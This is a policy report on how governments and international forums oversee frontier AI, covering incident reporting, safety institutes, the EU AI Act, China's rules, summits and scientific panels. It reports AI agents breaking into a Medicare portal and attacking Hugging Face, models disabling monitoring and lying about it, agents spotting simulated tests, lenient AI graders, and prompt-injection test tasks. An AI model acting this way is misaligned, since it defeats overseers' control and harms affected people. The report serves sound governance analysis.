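The definition of an incident in SB 53 is much narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agent injured nobody when it broke into the Medicare portal, so SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in.

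Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have "proven insufficient". He wants incident reporting to be mandatory, and he wants governments to be able to investigate serious incidents and see more of how companies use their models internally.

### What access yields in Britain

Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department, but it cannot demand a model from a developer or stop a release. Companies give it access by agreement, as they do CAISI.

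The institute's report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, is an example of what this can produce. Both OpenAI models, working unaided, compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The institute ran the models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers could not do, so it learned what they can do, not just what OpenAI's filters allow.

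The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they could do the same to a well-guarded company. But the institute had its own evidence to support OpenAI's rating of the models' hacking ability as "Critical". Without access to the models, British ministers would have had to rely on OpenAI's assessment. The test is also relevant to Conner's question about foreign governments, because it suggests that the unpublished American rules have not cut off Britain's institute from OpenAI, unless it got the models before the rules took effect.

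Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and Australia have similar bodies, and Germany recently set up an AI Security Institute. Many of these institutes belong to an international network. Most have far less to offer a developer than the British or American ones, and a company with limited staff time may not give every institute early access to every model. Smaller countries will often have to rely on tests run by others.

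### The European Union's legal powers

The EU has the broadest legal right to information. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed separate duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

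The EU's AI Act requires any developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same cutoff that Sacks called too low in an American proposal. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding that cutoff, or of learning that the model will exceed it. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

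The Commission can test such a model itself, and can ask for access to the source code to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw the model from the market. A company doesn't need a licence to launch a model in Europe, so the Commission has to act afterwards. That is a weakness if a dangerous model can't be recalled, for example because anyone can download its weights.

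The Act's duties are general, so a code of practice describes in detail how to meet them. The AI Office asked independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About 1,000 companies, academics and other participants took part over several drafts, and the final code came out in July 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, complained that model developers had privileged access to the drafters through separate workshops. The complaint has some force, but developers know most about what a safety test involves, and in this process they had to defend their preferences against written comments from others.

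Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies.

Under the code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. With a similar deadline, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach weeks sooner. But the EU's rules might not have covered an agent like OpenAI's, because the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. It is less certain how far they apply to models kept inside the company, where the most advanced ones spend their first weeks or months.

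The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The panel gives people who understand the models a direct route to officials who can restrict them, which narrows the expertise-authority gap. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it would use the strongest of them against a large American company.

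### Registration in China

China has the firmest control over what reaches the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company hands over information about its training data, its lists of blocked words and the questions it used to test the model. Regulators can also try out the service. The James Madison Institute calls this "veto power" over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say.

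Much of the assessment is about speech. The official standard for testing these services lists content that violates "core socialist values" as the first risk, and also covers discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. A model could pass such a test and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so the government learns little from registration about a laboratory's most advanced internal work.

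Chinese policy documents do address the larger risks. Standards and cybersecurity bodies issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Its principles include preventing loss of control, and it lists the misuse of AI in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. But the framework is not legally binding, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law, and regulators cannot use it to demand an unreleased model.

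Foreign safety institutes often deal with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese researchers launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than an agency. Its members can test models, but the association has no authority over the companies that build them. Asia Society concludes that the Chinese government still has no body with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. The government can stop a chatbot from launching, but it may therefore not know whether a Chinese company's internal model is dangerous.

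### Embedded evaluators

Under all these arrangements, officials mostly see a nearly finished model or a written account of one. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access like an employee's, and can watch a model during training, read internal discussions and ask engineers what worries them. When one OpenAI team noticed the messages that agents were leaving one another before the Hugging Face attack, nobody outside the company had any way to find out. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the messages and asked what they said.

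American bank supervisors have worked in a similar way for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, keeps examiners permanently assigned to the largest ones. The examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot send them away. The agency can also order the bank to change its practices. The examiners' findings are confidential by law, and senior examiners generally have to wait a year after leaving the agency before they can work for a bank they examined.

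Supervisors with all these powers can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had identified many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. They already had the access and legal authority to do so. Supervisors of an AI system might have less time to act.

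Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with the evaluators by November.

The arrangement is still much weaker than bank supervision. Anthropic volunteered for it and could end it, the evaluators cannot order the company to do anything, and no government is entitled to the information they see. Amodei also writes that the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry, which overstates the accord. Its signatories promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and a company could keep that promise by hosting one visit a year and handing over some documents.

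A law could correct much of this by giving evaluators a right of entry, letting the government choose them, and requiring them to report to officials under secrecy like that for bank examinations. Staffing would be harder, since bank supervisors recruit from a large profession of accountants and analysts, and AI has nothing like it.

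## Which international forums deal with AI safety, and what have they agreed?

Governments have created many international forums on AI since 2023, but none has produced a binding limit on building systems that nobody could control. The most specific promises on that subject came from companies rather than states, at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

| Forum | Governments | Companies and researchers | Main product | Binding? | Loss of control |
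|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | Attended | Declaration on frontier risks | No | Named as a risk |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China did not sign | Attended; 16 companies made promises | Company commitments | No | Described in detail |
| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 signatories, without the US and UK | Attended | Statement on inclusive AI | No | Absent from the statement |
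| Delhi summit, 2026 | More than 80 signatories, with the US and China | Attended | Declaration on sharing AI's benefits | No | Absent from the declaration |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Join its workshops | Joint tests and a guide for evaluators | No | Not tested |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Companies file reports; executives met leaders | Hiroshima code and reporting framework | No | Code mentions self-copying models |
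| UN Global Dialogue | 163 delegations | More than 1,000 organisations | Co-chairs' summary | No | Human oversight was on the agenda |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, none Western | Attend the linked conference | Founding agreement | No clear commitments | No known commitment |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the US | Some business cooperation | Declaration on supply chains | No | No |
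| Council of Europe convention | European and other states | Observed the drafting | Treaty on AI and human rights | Yes, once in force, for states that ratify | Only indirectly |

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named unintended "issues of control" as one source. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should have a role in testing models before release. Britain and the United States now run voluntary testing that grew out of that agreement.

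Six months later in Seoul, ministers issued a statement that described the risks more precisely. It covers models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission. The ministers also planned to develop proposals by the next summit for shared risk thresholds, which are levels of danger that a model should not exceed without further safeguards. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

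The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States did not sign, and its vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain also refused, but it objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Counting the two refusals together as a rejection of AI safety is therefore misleading.

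The United States signed again at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments on dangerous models. Companies offered to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. The same week, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but his government could still endorse the declaration because it required so little.

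Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of shaping the summit. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

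The Delhi and Geneva summits are sixteen months apart. At the recent pace, the length of software task that AI agents can complete would double at least twice in that time. The summits are too infrequent to respond to a particular model, so they are mainly useful for getting governments and companies to make promises that others can hold them to later.

### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

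Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds, which is the closest any forum has come to a promise not to build an uncontrollable system.

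By late 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The signatories missing from its list included Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and all three Chinese companies. Most frontier American companies had therefore published a policy, though sometimes late. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it about three months after its own deadline.

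It is harder to tell whether the companies kept their other commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google said it was honouring them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping while its competitors carried on would help nobody. This is hard to reconcile with what it signed at Seoul. But the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, and governments appointed nobody to check compliance, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

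Anthropic's argument is a fair criticism of the whole approach. A promise to stop puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals have not stopped, which is also when the promise matters. California law now requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, as the companies had promised to do, and the EU's code of practice calls for signatories to have them. Neither requires a company to stop at a threshold shared by all developers.

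### The network of AI safety institutes

Government testing bodies have their own forum, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also suited the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute six months earlier.

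Members have run three joint tests, mainly to learn how to test models. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same standard questions in mathematics, reading and general knowledge, and compared how their choice of settings affected the scores. A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

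The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers gave two unnamed models simulated tools and tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data or money. Others were ambiguous, such as emailing private information to a contact when several contacts had the same name.

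The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14% to 35%. The best results in the earlier exercise, which used conversational tasks, were about 99%, but the comparison is rough because the models and topics differed. The low scores reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behavior, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools badly. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures. Each model had only one run per language.

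The results for AI graders may be more useful to governments. Testers often use a second model to mark the first, because people cannot read everything an agent does. In these tests, one grading model's marks differed from the human markers' in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans. When one task told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, both graders classed the request as harmless. This is a practical problem, because METR had to rely on a model for much of its reading after the Hugging Face attack. Human markers also disagreed with one another on some tasks.

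In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, the EU and Australia tested two open models on hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time, such as how much text the model could produce. These settings matter for diplomacy because two governments that use different ones could disagree about whether the same model is dangerous.

The United States is not named as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the hacking testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. None of the three exercises tested whether a model would resist correction or shutdown. In the English tasks, Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases in which an agent appeared to realise that its surroundings were simulated, and some agents took the harmful action while warning against doing it in reality. Simulated tests, including any of resistance to correction or shutdown, are less informative if the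 model can tell that they are simulated.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul with companies and civil society groups, just after finishing its first guide for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing a test's purpose, making results comparable and drawing out a model's best performance. Some basic matters remain unsettled. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in February members and companies had not agreed whether each evaluation should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Without such a theory, a government that wants to act on a test score will not know what the score implies.

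### The G7

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan held the presidency. It led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The risks listed in the code include models that copy themselves or train other models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the code's reporting framework, in which companies describe how they manage such risks. It published the first 20 reports in April 2025. The public can use the reports to compare companies' statements, but they provide little independent evidence because companies write their own answers and nobody tests the models.

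Officials updated the framework in May 2026 to draw on additional sources of data. AI executives joined the leaders for lunch at the Évian summit a month later, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the process. The leaders adopted nine declarations. The main one on AI called for products suited to children's ages and joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse. They also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Sharing this information would help with loss of control, but the Medicare breach showed that governments also need companies to report incidents to them.

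### The United Nations

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

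The agenda included safe and trustworthy AI and "robust human oversight", which gave delegations a natural place to raise loss of control. But UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the co-chairs' summary from the UN's technology office, lists four other areas of agreement: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. These are close to the priorities in governments' written submissions, which differed from those of most other groups.

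The AI for Good Global Commission, a separate UN-linked body with a similar emphasis, brings together about 44 heads of state, UN officials and executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At its first meeting in July, it made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These will go to a UN review in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first co-chairs found states still divided over the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. Governments could leave Geneva without settling those differences, but an agreed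 text will require some compromise. The text could plausibly recognise loss of control as a shared concern, but it is very unlikely to limit what anyone may build, not least because the United States still opposed global controls in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China was open to international oversight within the UN.

The process may also be short-lived. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, and its scientific panel has a three-year term. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting at which even sympathetic experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

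### China's organisation and America's supply-chain club

China and the United States are each building their own group. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later at a conference in Shanghai, where it will probably have its headquarters. China presents the organization as a way for countries to build their own AI abilities, in contrast to an exclusive Western club.

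At the July meeting, speakers said the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. They noted that it had no Western signatories and few African ones, although it is meant to help poorer countries. They also suggested that China has helped other countries develop AI more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The organisation is only a few months old and may still develop a real programme. An action plan that China's economic planning agency released at the conference does include "security governance" among its eight areas, alongside computing and open models.

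Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, deals with the supply of chips, minerals and other materials that AI needs. It reached 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Its declaration is not binding. Its first project is a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a statement favouring AI growth.

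Neither group was designed to prevent loss of control, but Pax Silica might eventually help. Its members include the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, and a shipment tracker could in principle help show where advanced chips go. Using a tracker this way would need a political decision that no member has made. Since the export controls on Fable 5 in June, many signatories have been more concerned about their own access to American models.

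### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty among these agreements. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day, and Japan and Canada followed in February 2025. Companies, academics and campaign groups observed the negotiations.

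Signing shows an intention to join, but a state is bound only after it ratifies and the convention takes effect. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures, it had not taken effect.

Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier AI. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI. Each state can apply the same rules to private companies or choose other measures for them. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a government could argue that the convention did not apply to them, although it does cover tests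 that might interfere with human rights.

A more promising clause requires parties to consider whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights that they need a moratorium or a ban. This gives negotiators a precedent for discussing prohibitions in a treaty, but the clause concerns how people use AI, and a ban on uncontrollable systems would have to apply while a company was still building one.

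### Did the summits lose their way?

Critics say that the summits began by focusing on catastrophic risk and turned into trade fairs, and the record largely supports them. The event was called the "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, the "Action Summit" in 2025 and the "Impact Summit" in 2026, when India's technology minister announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. The later summits' failure to take up risk thresholds is better evidence than the names or the pledges, because ministers at Seoul had planned to prepare thresholds for the Paris summit.

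Defenders reply that more countries now take part, most of which have no frontier AI company. A government trying to get reliable electricity to its universities has little reason to attend a meeting solely about the dangers of models it cannot build. But it is entitled to a say, because a system that escaped control could harm its citizens too. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written submissions to the UN came from Asia and Africa, whereas 28 countries had signed at Bletchley Park, where Britain chose the guests.

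Loss of control nearly disappeared from the agenda, and changes in the large powers' own priorities explain this better than wider membership does. The United States had a new government by the time of the Paris summit, and France, Britain and India all wanted AI investment. Wider membership is a good reason to add subjects, but if it were the cause, small groups of rich countries should have kept loss of control on their agendas. The G7 leaders at Évian said more about children's online safety and supply chains than about control of frontier models, and the ten-member network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name.

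*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, goes further and argues that better-designed summits cannot fix the problem, because the main players' interests conflict. It predicts rapid progress only after a crisis, and recommends that governments prepare draft agreements and emergency contacts beforehand. It is probably right that no change of format would have persuaded Washington to accept global controls in 2026. But a summit can still produce limited agreement when its host makes AI safety a priority. The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits took place during the same rivalry between the United States and China, and they produced a shared description of the danger and a set of company promises.

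Hosts could also discuss loss of control separately. The Bletchley Park summit had a broad meeting on one day and a smaller one on testing the next. The Geneva summit could cover development and investment in its main programme while a working group discusses loss of control. Choosing whom to invite would be difficult because China is not a member of the institute network, which does the technical work. The United States and China do sit together at the summits and the UN, but little technical work gets done there.

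## Can scientists from rival countries change what governments do?

Chinese and Western scientists have worked together on AI safety more steadily than their governments have. They reach officials by writing shared assessments of the evidence or by meeting unofficially and publishing what they agree on. Both methods have influenced what governments talk about, but there is much less evidence that either has changed what a government does. Scientists used similar methods to influence nuclear weapons policy during the Cold War and had some success.

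### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 wanted a shared account of the science, and the British government commissioned a report to provide one. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

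A team of more than 30 people writes the report, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and an advisory panel whose members represent more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback, which the writers use "where appropriate", so a government cannot remove a sentence it disputes. China has a representative on the panel. The United States is not among the countries listed, although many American researchers contributed.

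According to the 2026 edition, severe loss of control would require an AI system that had the ability to undermine human control, tended to use that ability, and was in a setting where it could. Researchers had already seen early signs of the ability and the tendency in laboratories. Some models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. But models could not reliably take other steps needed to survive on their own, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. The 2026 edition concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, but that experts disagreed about future systems and it was hard to say what level of ability should trigger mandatory safeguards.

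Parts of the report were outdated within months. In February, it estimated that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a person about half an hour, and judged that agents could not yet operate independently for long periods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been working together for days. Their attack was far milder than the report's scenarios, so it does not refute the main conclusion, but an official who relied on the report would have underestimated what agents could do by the summer.

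### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and broader. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. But in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans still serve on it, alongside two Chinese researchers, because members act in a personal capacity.

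Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members wrote their first report in about six weeks and published it on 1 July. Ressa told reporters at the United Nations launch that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Her description of consensus is fair, but the same process could also remove reassuring claims that some members dispute.

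The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes no policy recommendations, to keep its evidence out of politics. Bengio said at the launch that governments could negotiate policy in the UN's separate Global Dialogue. Many governments had hoped for recommendations. Two weeks before the launch, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, had asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". In practice, the panel separates evidence from policy less strictly than Bengio suggests. It calls regular structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and describes a UN platform for it as promising, which is close to a recommendation.

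The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it cannot study how an agent might escape an army's control, even though the underlying technology may be the same as in cases it can study, where an agent escapes a company's control.

The panel can publish short briefs to respond faster than an annual report allows. It released its first on 21 September, ten weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now coincided "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control agents now, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming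 a matter of collective security between countries.

### Is the panel independent?

The most detailed criticism came a week after the first report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. It has published no declarations of its members' interests. In its report, the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, but takes much of its evidence on capabilities from developers and groups close to them. Tucker and colleagues do not allege that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

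They also complain that the report overemphasizes catastrophic risk, reflecting the interests of the panel's best-known members. This is less convincing, since the report also covers health, jobs, children's rights and the languages that AI serves badly. Their point about disclosure is much stronger. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries when governments set up the panel, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Oweke adds that the founding resolution did not specify how the panel should make its rules, so the co-chairs have to work them out themselves.

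Before the report came out, the EU's delegate asked at a General Assembly meeting on 19 June how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice. Ressa replied that the members were balanced by region, gender and discipline, served as individuals, drafted collectively and would keep consulting every region (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). She said that a member could refuse to support a passage and "that dissent stays visible". Collective drafting makes it harder for one member to slip in a favourable sentence. But Ressa did not mention declarations of interest or rules for stepping aside, and the published report shows little dissent beyond a general notice that no member need endorse every point.

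The issue came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Publishing each member's interests would cost little and would let governments judge such ties for themselves. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' interests.

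### Lessons from the climate panel

Diplomats often compare the UN's AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science since 1988.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Britain, after the Bletchley Park summit | UN General Assembly | Two UN agencies |
| Who approves the text | The chair and writers | The panel's members | Governments approve the main summary line by line |
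| Time between full reports | About a year | A year, as planned | Six to seven years |
| Recommends policies? | No | No | No |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments soften findings they dislike. Bengio cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as a reason for keeping governments out of the AI panel's text. But approval also commits governments, because a delegation that has accepted a sentence about warming cannot easily dismiss it at the next negotiation. No government has accepted any sentence in either AI report.

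An AI panel can't copy the IPCC, because a cycle of six or seven years would be too slow to be useful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes. If governments sat on that council, they could object publicly without delaying the report, and findings with no objections would carry more weight in negotiations.

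Government approval does not guarantee action either. The IPCC's first report in 1990 helped lead to a climate treaty two years later, but global emissions kept rising. When a journalist raised a similar point with Bengio at the launch, he replied that scientists could campaign outside the panel for policies, as he and Ressa do.

### Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists

The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio convenes them with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Most are senior academics, and some are former officials or people from companies. They end each meeting with a short public statement. In Beijing they proposed red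 lines for AI, and in Venice they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. These are Track 2 talks, so the statements don't bind any government.

Officials take part directly in a parallel process run by Singapore, whose government invited researchers to a two-day meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all in a personal capacity. The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office also had people there. The list of contributors includes nobody from a US government agency.

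The contributors agreed on research priorities. For loss of control, these include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check human oversight when companies hand part of that job to other AI systems. The contributors also set out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people must be able to interrupt them. They state that they did not write a policy document. Rivals can sign up to shared research because, as the contributors say, it puts them at little or no competitive disadvantage. The consensus is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a limit that put them at a disadvantage. The contributors also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that more research alone would not solve the problem.

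Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, does much of the practical work between the two sides. It supplied a lead writer, a member of the steering committee and part of the secretariat for the Singapore document. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Few organisations have trusted contacts in both China and the West, so losing one could set the talks back considerably.

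Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang are also on Singapore's steering committee. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other three advise it. These documents all conclude that loss of control deserves attention, but officials should not count this as several independent findings, because the same people contributed to them. The UN panel is a somewhat better check because governments chose its members from a much wider field, though Bengio co-chairs that too.

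These overlaps also help scientists' ideas reach governments. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, another member of Singapore's steering committee, has chaired an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. He can explain a foreign scientist's concern to officials who would not read the statement themselves.

Brookings, a think tank in Washington, brings in more people with government experience. Since 2019 it has held an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua on AI and national security, and participants have published a shared glossary. It also helps run the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which meets under the Chatham House rule, so participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. The rule helps people speak frankly but makes their influence hard to trace.

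At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that American and Chinese specialists compare ways of testing for loss of control without first agreeing to any limits. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that official talks still mattered because they signal approval from Beijing. China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to favour official talks, but Chan's point is plausible because Chinese scientists have more room to cooperate once their leaders have endorsed the subject.

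### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In 1958 the American and Soviet leaders agreed to ask scientists whether instruments could detect secret nuclear tests. Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva that July and August. Unlike the AI dialogues, the meeting was official, and governments chose the delegations. The experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They thought it would have a good chance of detecting explosions as small as five kilotons, about a third the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

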